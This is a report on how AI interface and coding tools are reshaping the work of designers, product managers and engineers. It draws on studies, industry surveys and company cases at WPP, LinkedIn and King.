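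Software converted a picture of each homepage into a list of numbers and measured how similar every pair was. Under one choice of settings, 64 of the 73 sites (88%) fell into six visual styles. Sites in the largest group had a banner above a grid of identical cards, and they included two IT firms, a barber and a credit-card app. Other reasonable settings gave anything from three to twelve groups.

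A second measure, which does not group the sites, divides 1 by the average squared similarity over all pairings of sites, including each site paired with itself. The result was 12, on a scale from 1 (all 73 sites are identical) to 73 (the sites have nothing in common).

Without a comparison group, this score doesn't show that AI made the sites more alike. All the sites were promotional pages made in one course after the same lecture, and 73 small-business sites by human designers might also score well below 73. Websites were also becoming more alike long before generative AI. Imteyaz and colleagues cite earlier research in which differences in layout shrank by more than 30% after 2007, largely because developers adopted shared code libraries. Their own evidence that AI tools produce similar designs is weaker than they suggest. They found that the differences in appearance between pairs of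 tools fell within a narrow range, but those differences could all be large.

Recordings of nine students at work give a better idea of how defaults survive. In the stretches that could be analysed, students voiced 38 intentions before submitting a prompt but typed only 27. The ones they left out included an instruction not to use AI-generated images. As the sessions went on, students shifted from asking the tool to build something to asking for small adjustments. Of their 440 spoken judgements about the results, 15 concerned originality. An AI model did the first coding of these recordings and human checks were unfinished, so the exact figures are provisional.

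Many of the students wrote afterwards that they had tried to avoid a generic look, and on average they rated their control of the work at 67 out of 100. But students who felt more in control did not make noticeably more distinctive sites (the correlation was 0.06). Boussioux and colleagues argue that the students couldn't have known how distinctive their sites were, because each student saw one site and only the platform has all of them.

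A generator's defaults can also override local taste. In *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) show that a request for a Japanese retail chain's site produced a minimalist page, although Japanese web design tends to favour dense information. They propose "productive friction", in which the tool prompts the user about such choices before generating anything. They warn that deadlines could lead company teams to accept generic output until the brand loses its own style. The paper analyses these risks but doesn't measure how often they occur.

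### From acceptable screens to unnecessary designers

The argument against keeping designers is that teams employ them to get acceptable screens, which a colleague with an interface generator can now produce.

The claim about colleagues has become much more plausible since the 2024 diary study. Participants complained of inconsistent screens and expected a tool that ignored their company's design system (its library of approved components and styles) to be useful only for rough concepts. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5.5 inspected the supplied design system before every job and earned 93% of the points for consistency. Models can also use screenshots of their own screens to correct them. The remaining visual faults may also disappear. When the researchers trained a small model on 1,485 recorded repairs of faulty designs, professional designers preferred its work to the untrained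 version's in 90 of 100 comparisons.

A screen that students find acceptable in a still picture can still fail a customer who needs to correct an address. Diary study participants who said the tool couldn't replace designers were judging a 2024 product, so their opinion is weak evidence now. The error-handling failures described in *Design Theater* are more recent and more serious, especially because the colleague who generates the page may not notice them, and someone is still responsible for the result.

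The sameness of generated interfaces protects designers' jobs less than they might hope. Boussioux and colleagues point to research in which people liked typical designs more at first sight and warmed to unusual ones only after seeing them repeatedly. Their students also showed the sites to business owners and customers. In 65 documented feedback sessions, people asked for correct opening hours, working links and easier navigation, and nobody asked for a site that looked less like others. A shop may want its checkout to be conventional. Distinctiveness matters more for a brand campaign, so sameness is a stronger argument for hiring a brand designer than for hiring someone who designs forms.

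The claim that teams employ designers to get acceptable screens is the weaker part of the case. In the checkout example, the designer's most valuable decision was to remove the account step, and he made it before drawing anything. The *FigmaEval* briefs give the model decisions of that kind already made, because researchers extracted the briefs from finished designs and professional designers corrected them. High scores therefore show that AI can carry out a well-specified design, which puts jobs consisting mainly of such work at risk, but they are little evidence of who should write the specification.

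Participants in the diary study often wanted the tool for times when no designer was free. One researcher, who had many ideas to draw, said they "only have one designer". Using AI there takes no work from that designer, because the drawings would otherwise have come late or not at all, but it could remove the team's reason to hire a second one. None of these studies tested how far employers could go in hiring fewer designers. That would require a designer and a product manager to each brief the same current tool, and real customers to try to use both results.

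## Product teams that build prototypes by prompting

By 2025 some product teams were using AI tools to make working software as well as pictures of screens. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" that year for programming in which the user forgets that the code exists. *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* uses the term more broadly, to include work in which people still debug and check the result. For the paper, Li, Hou and colleagues interviewed 22 people for an hour each in May and June 2025: nine designers, four software engineers, three UX researchers, two product managers, and four founders or hybrid designer-developers.

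The researchers recruited partly through online groups for users of AI coding and design tools, and accepted only people who had used such a tool for professional work or a substantial side project. The interviews therefore show how willing users work, but not how many teams work this way or why others refuse to. Even among these users, many used the tools only for personal projects and early prototypes.

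### The four stages

Li and colleagues divide the work into four stages, and people often go back to an earlier stage. The table's middle column follows the division of labour in the checkout example.

| Stage | Who usually did the work | Who does it with vibe coding |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | The PM set the goal and the designer sketched a solution | One person in any role, often with a chatbot |
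| Generation | The designer drew detailed screens and an engineer coded them | Whoever had the idea prompts a tool for a working version |
| Debugging | The engineer who wrote the code | The person who prompted, then someone who knows the code |
| Review | Colleagues commented on drawings, and engineers checked the code | Colleagues try the working version, and engineers check anything meant for release |

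During ideation, participants broke a vague wish into parts that a tool could act on. One compared this to ordering a glass of water from a machine that might build the glass out of bricks unless told otherwise. Some also asked chatbots to compare strategies. In the online shop, the PM could describe the abandoned baskets to a chatbot and choose a remedy before she spoke to the designer. Being left out of that choice may hurt him more than losing the drawing work, because he removed the account step at this stage.

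In the generation stage, experienced users asked for small changes and went back a step when a change failed. They also built something that ran first, tested whether the sequence of steps made sense, and left the appearance for later, whereas teams used to settle the look of a screen before anyone coded it. Designers no longer had to wait for an engineer to code a prototype.

Debugging still needed expertise. Small changes to a layout could break other parts of the page, and database connections often failed. One participant used two coding assistants that undid each other's changes. A product manager sometimes just typed "error", let the tool look for the fault and then checked the fix. That check may be unreliable, since the study lists judging correctness among product managers' main difficulties. The technical problems date from mid-2025, and better tools have probably fixed many of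 them.

Participants trusted the tools less when more was at stake. They relied on them for early prototypes and familiar layouts, but much less for payments, live databases or anything with a large audience. One product manager thought a generated interface looked fine but wouldn't release it, because nobody had reviewed the code or checked its security.

### From handoff to shared work

*Content-Centric Prototyping of Generative AI Applications* (Subramonyam, Dieber and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 study that suggests how prompting can change the order of work between roles. The 39 professionals who took part worked in 13 trios, each with a product manager, an engineer and a UX designer or researcher. Each trio had about an hour to plan an AI tool that would write Instagram posts for a marketing agency. They wrote a prompt that would be part of the product and control what it produced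 for the agency's staff, rather than prompting an AI to write code (vibe coding).

Designers and engineers usually have their own documents, but in these sessions they had to work on the same prompt, and at first each tended to assume that writing it was the other's job. In most sessions the product manager took charge, mapping out the marketing process while the others mainly listened. Most teams then worked backwards from an advertisement they liked, looking for a prompt that would produce something similar.

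Once the teams had started prototyping, people in different roles exchanged ideas quickly. In one session, the designer wondered whether changing the customer's age would change the advertisement, and concluded that the model wasn't handling age correctly. The engineer suspected that the examples in the prompt were causing the problem and suggested removing them. If the screens had been designed and coded separately, the same exchange might have required a new design, a new build and another test.

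Subramonyam told LeadDev in *AI is changing how software teams work together* (2025) that a product's behaviour is "no longer handed off across roles, but negotiated". The sessions are weak evidence that handoffs have ended. The researchers put three people on the same video call with the same tool, so none of them could finish and pass the work on. The participants, whom a recruitment firm had found, also had no shared deadlines or history to manage.

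In Adobe Design's *Unexpected lessons from an AI-assisted prototyping experiment*, a designer describes working with one product manager and three engineers on Firefly, Adobe's image generator. The designer spent up to an hour sketching a few key screens, then used AI to build the feature directly in the product's code. Engineers reviewed the code changes before they were added to the main version. The team built two features in eight business days, and the designer came to rely on the engineers more than before. This is one company's account of a hand-picked team, with no comparison group.

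In contrast, some of the people Li and colleagues interviewed needed their coworkers less. One liked doing both the design and the code because "I avoid a lot of arguments." The difference is probably that people can make a disposable prototype alone but need engineers to check every step when they change a live product. Avoiding arguments also has a drawback, since an engineer who objects to a design may have found a real fault.

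### Product managers at Microsoft

Li and colleagues interviewed only two product managers. *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*, by Ulloa, Butler and colleagues at Microsoft, draws on a much larger sample. Between April and June 2025 the researchers emailed a survey to 5,111 product managers in one division of the company, and 885 (17%) replied. They also interviewed 15 of the respondents and examined usage records for the 731 who agreed. How often people said they used AI correlated only moderately with these records (0.37).

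Among Microsoft product managers who didn't manage other people, 73% used AI to draft or refine documents, 52% to summarise them, 22% for user research or data analysis, and 12% (91 people) to prototype ideas or write code. Microsoft develops these tools, gives its staff licences and encourages their use, so the share using AI to prototype or write code was probably lower at most other companies at the time. It has probably risen since.

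Those who did prototype could save a lot of time. One product manager turned a research paper into a working prototype in under two hours, and estimated that this would once have taken them or an engineer one or two days.

The survey also suggests why prototyping might spread. Ulloa and colleagues found that before giving a task to AI, product managers consider whether it is central to their professional identity, whether they would have to answer for the result, and how they and others would feel about it. A former journalist refused to let AI dilute their writing, while many were happy to delegate meeting notes. By this logic, product managers should find it easy to delegate an interface prototype. Drawing screens is central to a designer's identity but not to theirs, and a prototype has few consequences until somebody releases it.

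Product managers were firm that responsibility stays with people. One wrote that "accountability must not be delegated to non-human actors". Another let AI write a newsletter but remained accountable for it because it went out under their name. This principle came from the respondents, not from company policy. It rules out blaming the AI, but it doesn't settle who is accountable when three people have worked on a prototype.

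### Who counts as the author

Participants in *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* generally based ownership on intention. They saw the author as whoever decided what to build, set its limits and judged the results, even if AI wrote nearly all the code. One product manager said, "The work is still mine."

This works better for one person than for a team. The same product manager, at a large company, said "It's not really 'my design' anymore" about drafts that colleagues could freely change. A designer felt little connection to drafts that needed only approval. Intention may therefore be too weak a basis for authorship when a person contributes one sentence, such as the request for "a short, friendly checkout", and the tool supplies the rest.

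Li and colleagues also distinguish "intending the right design", which means getting the tool to produce what one has in mind, from "designing the right intention", which means working out what one ought to want. The PM who prompts her way to a three-field form has done the first, but she would be doing the second if she found out that shoppers leave because the shop demands an account. The worry is that fast prototyping rewards the first and leaves less time for the second. One designer said that a decent AI draft made it easy to skip the harder exploration that often leads to creative breakthroughs.

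The distinction gives designers some reason for confidence, since choosing the right goal is a large part of their expertise. But product managers also choose goals, and their title gives them a stronger formal claim to that work. If execution comes to take little effort, the two roles will have to compete for the choice of goals or share it. Elegant Hack's *Prototypes, Turf Wars, and Vibe Coding*, an opinion piece, predicts that prototyping will become "contested turf", because anyone who makes a prototype must decide how the software behaves. It proposes that designers do the prototyping while product managers concentrate on pricing, the market and keeping customers. That division makes sense, but a product manager who can test an idea in an afternoon has little reason to wait for a designer who is busy until next week.

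### Juniors, seniors and hidden AI use

Li and colleagues report that senior developers distrust AI-generated code, while juniors depend on it more and risk their reputations by using it. One engineer felt "a bit ashamed" to use AI in front of sceptical seniors and said its long-winded code "looks 'junior'". Other participants feared that companies would need fewer junior designers, and that those designers would become tool operators who never learn to develop a concept.

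The evidence for the clash between juniors and seniors is thin. Both remarks about sceptical seniors came from one engineer with less than three years' experience. None of the four software engineers had more than five years' experience, although two of the founders and hybrid designer-developers did. The study therefore mostly shows what less experienced engineers believe their seniors think. Sceptical seniors were also less likely to be interviewed, because all participants had to be users of the tools.

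Product managers at Microsoft often felt social pressure to use AI. Some in Ulloa and colleagues' survey felt they had no choice but to use it, and one described a "visibility game" in which people who feared for their jobs publicised even trivial uses. Others said that colleagues who opposed AI discouraged them from using it. So whether workers hide or advertise their use of AI seems to depend on what their employer and colleagues reward.

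People may also hide their use of AI out of pride. For *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people in several professions who used generative AI at least weekly. Some saw removing the signs of AI from their work as proof of their expertise. Hiding AI use makes it harder for colleagues to learn from one another and, in a product team, to review one another's work. A designer who doesn't know that AI chose the order of the fields may assume that the PM had a reason for it and leave it alone.

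One researcher told Li and colleagues that teams should record their prompts, the AI's contributions, people's edits and who approved what. These records would help teams find the source of a fault, but they would also expose people to the stigma they are trying to avoid. The records would probably be more honest if everyone had to keep them, including senior staff.

### A product manager brings a prototype

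Suppose the shop's PM spends two hours with one of these tools and brings the designer a working checkout. It fits on one page, accepts a test card and ends with a green tick. It also asks shoppers to create an account, a common feature that the tool added though the PM hadn't mentioned it.

A colleague who now brings a designer a prototype would previously have brought a problem and some figures, and the designer would have settled the structure before the details. Marcut, who runs a design studio, points out in *The Prototype Is Done. What's Left to Design?* that a finished-looking prototype presents every decision at once, and that each one feels settled because people can already click through the prototype. Marcut advises designers to treat it as a new kind of brief and to ask what its maker was trying to find out before they criticise how it looks.

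The designer learns that the PM wanted to test one page against three. The PM chose the single page deliberately, but the account step, the required phone number and most of the wording came from the tool. The designer removes the account step, makes the phone number optional and notices that the prototype has no screen for a declined card. He then rebuilds the page with the shop's approved components, tests it with shoppers and passes it to the engineer.

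There are still two handoffs, but the first now involves a prototype instead of a description. The designer can see what the PM means, and a bad idea may fail before anyone has spent a week on it. One product manager, interviewed for Marcut's *Product in the Age of AI*, tells designers to treat such prototypes as "the most detailed set of requirements you've ever had". However, much of the detail may be accidental, as the account step was, so the designer has to find out which parts anyone required.

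Reviewing can also take up the time that the tool saves. Suppose the designer used to spend ten hours making a clickable prototype of each new idea, and now spends three hours questioning and correcting one the PM has made. He saves seven hours if the PM still brings only one idea. But prototypes are now so quick to make that she may bring four, and reviewing them takes him 12 hours, two more than before. The team has explored more ideas, which may be worth the time, but the designer has less work of his own to show for it. Another product manager interviewed by Marcut expects designers who are "stuck styling AI output" to leave for jobs where employers trust their judgement.

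The PM could also skip the designer. Packt's *Your Next Feature Request Might Already Be a Working Prototype*, a newsletter for web developers, describes product managers who forward a prototype to a developer and ask how long it would take to "make it real". If the shop's PM did this, the designer wouldn't see the page until it went live. The engineer would have to judge both the code and the design, and might well leave the account step in.

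Suppose the page goes live with a fault that charges shoppers twice if they press the payment button twice. The AI wrote the button's code from the PM's prompt, the designer approved the sequence of screens, and the engineer reviewed the code and released it. If the author is the person whose intention the page carries out, that is the PM, but she could hardly have found the fault. By engineering custom, the engineer is responsible. Developers quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) insist that AI doesn't own the code, and one still reviews every line and takes responsibility for how it runs.

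That custom is fair only if the engineer gets enough time and a manageable amount of code. Another developer quoted there complains about junior engineers who leave "giant, untested" changes for their colleagues to review, and calls it "a dereliction of duty". The same objection applies to a PM who passes on thousands of lines of code she can't read. The shop could avoid much of this by agreeing beforehand who approves what. The PM might be responsible for the decision to try a single page, the designer for the sequence of screens and what happens when a card payment fails, and the engineer for the payment code, which may be safer to rewrite than to repair.

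Without such a record, the designer's share of the work is easy to miss. Li and colleagues warn that the people who merge the final version may get most of the credit, while those who debugged the AI's output get little. In the shop's case, a manager might remember that the PM made a checkout in two hours and forget the designer's three hours of corrections. The manager might then think the designer was less necessary than he was, and that mistake could affect his job.

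## Designers who now ship code

Product managers who build prototypes are taking on some of designers' work, and designers are taking on some of engineers' work. A survey by two venture capital firms, Designer Fund and Foundation Capital, suggests that many designers have gone well beyond prototypes. Their AI in Design 2026 report draws on 906 responses from designers in more than 60 countries and on over 25 interviews (*How designers are evolving their tools, craft, and teams with AI*, 2026).

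Half of the respondents had put AI-generated code into production, the live version of a product that customers use, according to the report's chapter *Craft* (2026). The share was 68% at early-stage companies, 50% at growth-stage companies and 33% at public ones. Only 20% of all respondents call themselves design engineers, so even if all of them had shipped such code, 37.5% of the other respondents had too.

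The overall figure therefore depends on where the respondents work. If a tenth of designers worked at early-stage companies, a fifth at growth-stage ones and the rest at public ones, the same rates would give about 40%. A designer who once corrected a button's colour also counts the same as one who builds whole features. For early-stage companies, Foundation Capital's *How AI is reshaping design in tech* (2026) gives 66% in its text but 84% in a chart.

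Weekly use of AI for design tasks rose from 54% to 91% in a year, according to Designer Fund's *AI in Design 2026* (2026). The earlier survey, Foundation Capital's *The State of AI in Design*, had just over 400 respondents. With samples of these sizes, chance could explain only about 5 points of the 37-point rise. A change in who answered could explain more, because both surveys relied on volunteers and did not follow the same people.

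Both sponsors have a financial interest in the subject. Designer Fund lists Stripe, Notion and Framer among its investments in a description published by Rosenfeld Media. Foundation Capital calls Framer and Stripe its portfolio companies. All three companies appear in the report's case studies. A survey about AI in design probably attracts designers who already like using AI, especially if they hear about the survey through investors in technology companies. So even if the respondents answered truthfully, 50% is probably too high for designers in general.

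### From a small fix to a live product

Suppose the online shop's designer notices that the card fields sit too close together on small phones. He describes the problem to a coding assistant, which edits the right file in a separate copy of the shop's code. He checks the form in a browser and submits a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the main code. Automated tests run, an engineer reads the change, and the new version goes live. If something breaks, somebody has to notice, find the cause and reverse the change.

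AI helps designers most with the early steps of a code change. The later steps usually depend on engineers, who set up the tests and know what else the change might affect. Adjusting spacing is fairly safe, but changing what happens when a bank declines a card could involve the payment service, stored customer data and security, and a designer may not be able to tell from the screen that anything is wrong.

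*The UX Designer's Nightmare* (Webster, 2026) gives a smaller example, a switch that looks right but doesn't work with a keyboard or a screen reader. Webster, a designer with over 20 years' experience, thinks designers should never submit code they can't explain, and wants them to prompt for users' needs while engineers prompt for the code's structure and speed. That would catch more faults, but designers would have to wait for engineers, and avoiding that wait is much of the attraction of shipping alone.

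Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley studied a US technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025, conducting more than 40 interviews. In *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, published in Harvard Business Review, they report that designers and product managers began writing code. Engineers then spent more time correcting that code, coaching colleagues who were vibe coding and finishing incomplete pull requests. Much of this help took place in chat threads and quick conversations at someone's desk, so managers could easily overlook it.

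An engineer's approval is also weaker protection than it sounds. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, which are AI systems that write code and carry out other tasks. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely.

Coding models have improved greatly since 2025, so each change from a designer probably needs fewer corrections now. But designers can also submit more changes, and an engineer who spends five minutes on each of 30 small fixes still loses two and a half hours.

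### Adoption by type of designer

In *AI Tool Adoption and Loyalty among Product, Industrial, and UX/UI Designers*, Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami (2026) compared 337 designers from 40 countries and regions. Their survey ran from August 2025 to February 2026 and asked about each designer's latest project. UX/UI designers work on digital interfaces and industrial designers mostly on physical goods. The survey's "product designer" category covers both, although most people in it had worked on something digital.

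| | Product designers | UX/UI designers | Industrial designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number surveyed | 119 | 99 | 119 |
| Used AI on the project | 88.2% | 87.9% | 73.9% |
| Used AI daily (AI users only) | 54.3% | 60.9% | 28.4% |
| Project was purely digital | 58.8% | 83.8% | 12.6% |
| Coding tools, as a share of all AI tools named | 4.0% | 2.8% | 1.4% |

Industrial designers' lower adoption seems to depend more on the type of project than on their profession. Once Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami controlled for project type, country, experience and education, the difference between the three groups was no longer statistically significant. The odds of using AI on a physical project were about a quarter of those on a digital one. The two explanations are hard to separate, though, because only one UX/UI designer had worked on a physical product.

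In Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami's survey, UX/UI designers named coding tools only 14 times in all, so at most 14% of them named one. In the survey by the investors Designer Fund and Foundation Capital, 76% had used a coding tool such as Claude Code or Cursor. Part of the gap comes from differences in the questions. The investors counted anyone who had ever used a coding tool, whereas Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami asked about one project and offered no coding tool as a tick box, so designers had to type the name in. Some may also have used ChatGPT to write code.

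The rest of the difference probably comes from who took part. Of the 337 designers, 43% were in Iran, and designers there had less than half the odds of using AI, perhaps because they have access to fewer tools. The comparison also left out the 40 graphic designers who answered the survey. Neither sample represents designers worldwide, but the contrast suggests shipping code was much more common around venture-backed technology companies than elsewhere.

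UX/UI designers in this sample also used AI less when making things. In a statistical model, a typical UX/UI designer had an estimated 87% chance of using it while defining the problem and a 44% chance while developing solutions. The investors' picture of designers as builders didn't fit them well, at least in early 2026.

### Capability, time and judgement

Designers who code or prototype with AI were twice as likely as other designers to say that it made them feel creative and capable, according to *The year designers stopped being just designers* (2026), Artificial Studio's summary of the survey. The company, which sells AI tools, also reports that 53% of all respondents felt their relationship with their work had improved, while 18% said their job satisfaction had fallen.

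Shipping code might feel good. The checkout designer, for example, no longer has to persuade anyone to schedule a ten-minute fix. But the survey can't isolate the effect of coding, since confident designers may be the first to try it. Feeling capable also differs from feeling secure in a job, and surveys of designers, researchers and product managers measure the two separately.

Respondents, like some of the people Li and colleagues interviewed, worried that speed leaves too little time for ideas to mature. Artificial Studio reports that one designer at an early-stage company said the expectation of extreme speed had "annihilated the joy and pride of the job". That complaint is more about the deadline than the tool, and a manager could fix it by not filling all the saved time with more work.

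They also feared that younger designers will not develop judgement if AI does part of the process for them. The investors' survey reports this opinion but doesn't test it. Webster cites a controlled study in which people who coded with AI scored 17% lower on a comprehension test than people who coded by hand, with the widest gap in debugging. The study is most relevant to designers who ship code, because they may do so for years without learning to find its faults.

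### More control or more work

In the investors' survey, 65% of designers said they were taking on more product or engineering work, and 40% said product managers and engineers were contributing more to design. These figures don't measure hours, so they don't show whether designers gained more work than they lost. Designers may also notice their own extra tasks more readily than other people's.

Designer Fund reports that the share of respondents who said AI had reduced collaboration rose from 5% to 20% in a year. Some described spending more time prompting alone. About a third said collaboration had become messier because it was less clear who was responsible for what.

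Employers have raised their expectations of designers faster than they have updated how they evaluate, pay and hire them. In the same survey, 73% of designers felt that expectations for output, quality and speed were rising, and 43% said their companies expect working prototypes. Only 28% of design leaders said their companies had formally updated evaluation, pay or hiring, with 8% reporting changes to performance metrics and 4% reporting changes to pay structure.

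In *Design has been too settled for too long*, Budd (2026) takes these figures to show that people are working in a new way "while still being judged by the old rules". If the shop reviews its designer by counting finished screens, he gets no credit for an afternoon spent repairing the card form. The pay figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company can give a designer a raise without changing its pay structure, but it does suggest that few employers had decided that a designer who ships code holds a different and better-paid job. If the shop's designer goes from 40 hours a week to 44 on the same salary, his hourly pay falls by 9%.

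Hiring criteria had changed somewhat more. Half of the leaders put more emphasis on AI fluency, and nearly as many did so for systems thinking and strategic skills. Only 5% put less emphasis on the quality of execution. For technical and coding skills, 22% put more emphasis, according to Artificial Studio. Webster, by contrast, sees LinkedIn job adverts increasingly demanding production-ready work from designers. The survey is better evidence than one person's observations, though the leaders surveyed may not write the adverts.

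Atlassian (2026) found that roles had widened across knowledge work, not just in design. In its survey of 1,000 US knowledge workers in May and June 2026, 92% said their responsibilities had grown beyond their original job description in the past year. People who didn't use AI were seven times as likely as the heaviest users to say their role had stayed the same. Atlassian sells workplace software, so it has an interest in showing that AI makes employees more valuable.

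That ratio makes the difference sound larger than it is. If 3% of the heaviest users and 21% of non-users had said so, the ratio would be seven, yet nearly four in five non-users could still have had a growing role. Using AI couldn't have directly caused that growth. Some heavy users may also have turned to AI because their jobs were already growing. Atlassian reports nothing about pay.

Two of its other results matter more to designers. Daily AI users were twice as likely to handle specialised tasks without consulting an expert, and marketers were the only group in which over half of heavy users took on both more creative and more technical work. When a marketer makes a shop's sale banner without asking the graphic designer, the marketer's role grows partly by taking over some of the designer's work.

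The Berkeley study comes closest to explaining how control turns into extra work. The company didn't order employees to use AI, but they took on new tasks because they could, and many found it rewarding. Expectations can then rise until "what was once extra effort becomes standard performance", as Ye told Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school in an interview. Ranganathan and Ye add that workers took on work that might previously have justified hiring someone. The study covers only one company, but it shows how a designer can enjoy a wider role that also removes the reason to employ another designer.

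Budd, a former design founder who now invests in startups and helps curate a summit on design and AI, describes an optimistic case for designers in *The Bull And Bear Case For Digital Design* (2026). Designers would need less permission. They could fix a confusing page themselves instead of arguing for a place in the engineers' schedule, and the best would come to resemble product leaders. Even in this optimistic case, Budd expects fewer designers, each with more influence.

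In Budd's pessimistic case, some designers who blamed a lack of engineering time for the failure of ideas that were never very good will lose that excuse. The greater risk for large design teams is that AI may give product managers and engineers, who already have more power in most companies, enough design ability to leave designers out. Budd argues that many companies can't tell great design from "plausible design". The remaining designers would check components and tidy up screens that others had already decided on.

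Budd hopes for the first outcome and fears the second. He suggests that large technology companies might cut design teams by half or more, but offers no data for this. The survey's gap between early-stage and public companies partly fits his account, since designers seem freer to ship code where fewer people can stop them. But startups have always asked people to cover several jobs, so their designers may ship code partly because nobody else is available.

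Shipping code gives a designer more control only if he also gets to choose what to change. At the online shop, the designer could spend every Friday fixing spacing from a list the product manager wrote, and his employer could truthfully report that he ships code. But if he still needs her approval to remove the account step, he has taken on some of the engineer's work without gaining any say over the product.

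## Employers that redrew job roles: WPP, LinkedIn and King

Many designers began shipping code without a new job description, but three large companies changed the jobs themselves. WPP, a London advertising group, merged tens of thousands of job titles. LinkedIn, the professional network, created a job that combines product management, design and engineering. King, the maker of the mobile game Candy Crush Saga, cut about 200 jobs in 2025, and some staff said AI tools would take over their work. Microsoft owns both LinkedIn and King.

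| | WPP | LinkedIn | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The board and senior managers | The chief product officer | Senior managers, during Microsoft's wider layoffs |
| Who gained tasks | Unclear | Product managers, designers and engineers, from one another | AI tools, according to unnamed staff |
| Who lost tasks | Unclear for designers | Specialists lost sole control of their craft | Level designers and writers, according to unnamed staff |
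| Headcount | Down 8.7% during 2025 | No known change due to the model | About 200 jobs cut |

### WPP's 600 role types

WPP used to have about 55,000 job titles for roughly 100,000 employees. According to *AI is rewriting the rules of job titles* (Grainger, 2026), it replaced them with 600 "role archetypes" that cover 85% of its workforce. That averages about 140 people per archetype, compared with fewer than two per title before.

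The figures come from Josh Bersin, who runs a human resources research firm. In *How WPP, The World's Leading Ad Agency, Is Transforming Itself With AI*, his notes to an earlier podcast with WPP's head of people strategy, he gave the figures as 60,000 job titles and fewer than 600 replacements. The exact numbers are therefore uncertain, though the scale of the reduction is clear.

WPP's board had asked for higher productivity. The company used its own AI, along with software from Reejig, to map what staff did each day, then grouped similar jobs together. Bersin writes that this prepared the roles for WPP Open, its AI platform, and helped some people find new jobs.

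Suppose a digital designer, a visual designer and a presentation designer all become "designer". The new title doesn't by itself change their tasks, but their managers can now move them between teams more easily, compare their pay, and choose among all three if one job has to be cut. The presentation designer may welcome the chance to do something other than slides, while a specialist who was paid more under a separate title may lose out. Aaron Olman, a consultant whom Grainger interviewed, warns of "title deflation", in which staff lose status on paper, and advises employers to make pay and progression explicit.

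WPP had considered a more radical version in 2023. Daniel Hulme, its chief AI officer, told Mi3, an Australian marketing publication, that he wanted to assign people by skill instead of job title, using a map of skills that each worker could correct. Such a map could probably record a designer's knowledge of animation software more easily than her ability to talk clients out of bad ideas.

Neither these figures nor WPP's headcount separates designers from media buyers or accountants, so they can't show whether designers gained or lost tasks. Birchall's *WPP's sweeping restructure could save £500 million* (2026) puts the company's headcount at 108,044 in 2024 and 98,655 at the end of 2025. WPP also lost business over that period, including Coca-Cola's North American account. According to Storyboard18's *WPP slashes global workforce as revenue contracts*, the company attributed its staff reductions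 in early 2025 largely to falling revenue. Its workforce that summer was about 6% smaller than a year earlier, while revenue was down 2.4% like-for-like and 7.8% as reported. Lost revenue could explain most of the decline in staff or less than half of it, depending on which revenue measure is used.

WPP is due to make more cuts under a plan to save £500 million by 2028. Marie-Claire Barker, one of its two chief people officers, told Birchall that these would mainly affect human resources and finance, where AI will automate some tasks. HRKatha, an Indian human resources publication, reports that the plan also puts the creative agencies Ogilvy, VML and AKQA into one unit, WPP Creative. This could affect designers, because the combined unit may not need three separate design teams.

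WPP also promises staff more chances to switch disciplines. About 12,000 employees had used its AI training by July 2026, for a total of 120,000 hours. That averages ten hours per person, which is enough time to learn a tool but hardly enough for another profession.

### LinkedIn's full stack builder

At LinkedIn, a "full stack builder" takes a product from idea to launch, whatever their original profession. Software engineers use "full stack" for someone who works on both the screens people see and the systems behind them. Tomer Cohen, then LinkedIn's chief product officer, described the company's pilot of the role on Lenny's Podcast (2025). LinkedIn gave the role a formal title and career ladder, according to the episode notes, *Why LinkedIn is turning PMs into AI-powered "full stack builders"*.

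Cohen argued that the change was needed because organisational bloat had stretched the time to develop a feature to six months. Lenny's Newsletter summarises the remedy as a platform, AI agents and a change of culture, and says that culture mattered most. LinkedIn had to customise its tools because, in Cohen's view, off-the-shelf AI never works on a large company's code. Some of its agents criticise ideas and look for vulnerabilities. To change the culture, the company celebrated early successes and updated its performance reviews.

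LinkedIn's training is clearest for new entrants. It closed its associate product manager programme and planned to start an associate product builder programme in January 2026, according to Briefly's *Why LinkedIn is scrapping its associate product manager program*. LinkedIn's job advert *Associate Product Builder (APB)* describes a full-time two-year role that is "a blend between Product Manager, Designer and Engineer". If the programme divided the time equally among the three crafts, each entrant would get eight months of design, less than a junior designer gets in a first year. But the crafts overlap, and someone who builds a whole product practises all three at once.

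Applicants submit a working product instead of a résumé, and in the final interview they build something from start to finish while assessors watch. Cohen, who has since left LinkedIn, said that judgement separated the best candidates from the good ones more than skill with the tools did (Supra Insider podcast, *The rise of the full stack builder*).

Watching candidates build something in an interview is a reasonable way to see how they make choices. It is a weaker test of whether they would find the right problem to solve, because an interview is too short for research such as a week of observing shoppers.

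The public evidence of results is mainly Cohen's own observations. He found that LinkedIn's top performers adopted the tools fastest. AI could still help weaker staff catch up, as many people had expected, because the first people to adopt a tool don't necessarily gain the most from it. Cohen is also the executive who introduced the model, and his observation about adoption can't establish that the products improved or that LinkedIn needed fewer people to make them.

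Cohen expects some specialists to remain alongside the builders. Designers at LinkedIn could therefore stay designers, but builders' jobs would include design too. The number of specialist jobs will depend on how often builders decide they need help.

### What King said and what its staff said

Before the layoffs, King presented AI as a tool to help its designers. Candy Crush Saga had more than 18,700 levels by May 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that designers would find it "extremely difficult" to update them all without a first pass by AI. King's Sahar Asadi had called AI a "co-pilot for designing" in an interview quoted in GameFromScratch's *Candy Crush Developer King Announce Layoffs*.

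In July 2025 King cut around 200 staff as part of wider layoffs across Microsoft's games business, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Laid off King staff are reportedly being replaced by AI tools*. The claim that AI tools would replace them comes from unnamed employees who spoke to the trade publication MobileGamer.biz for *Laid off King staff set to be replaced by the AI tools*. They said the cuts fell mostly on middle managers and on people who write interface text and stories, and that many level designers and user researchers were also at risk. One said level designers had spent months building tools to produce levels more quickly, and that the tools were now "basically replacing the teams". King and Microsoft did not comment before publication.

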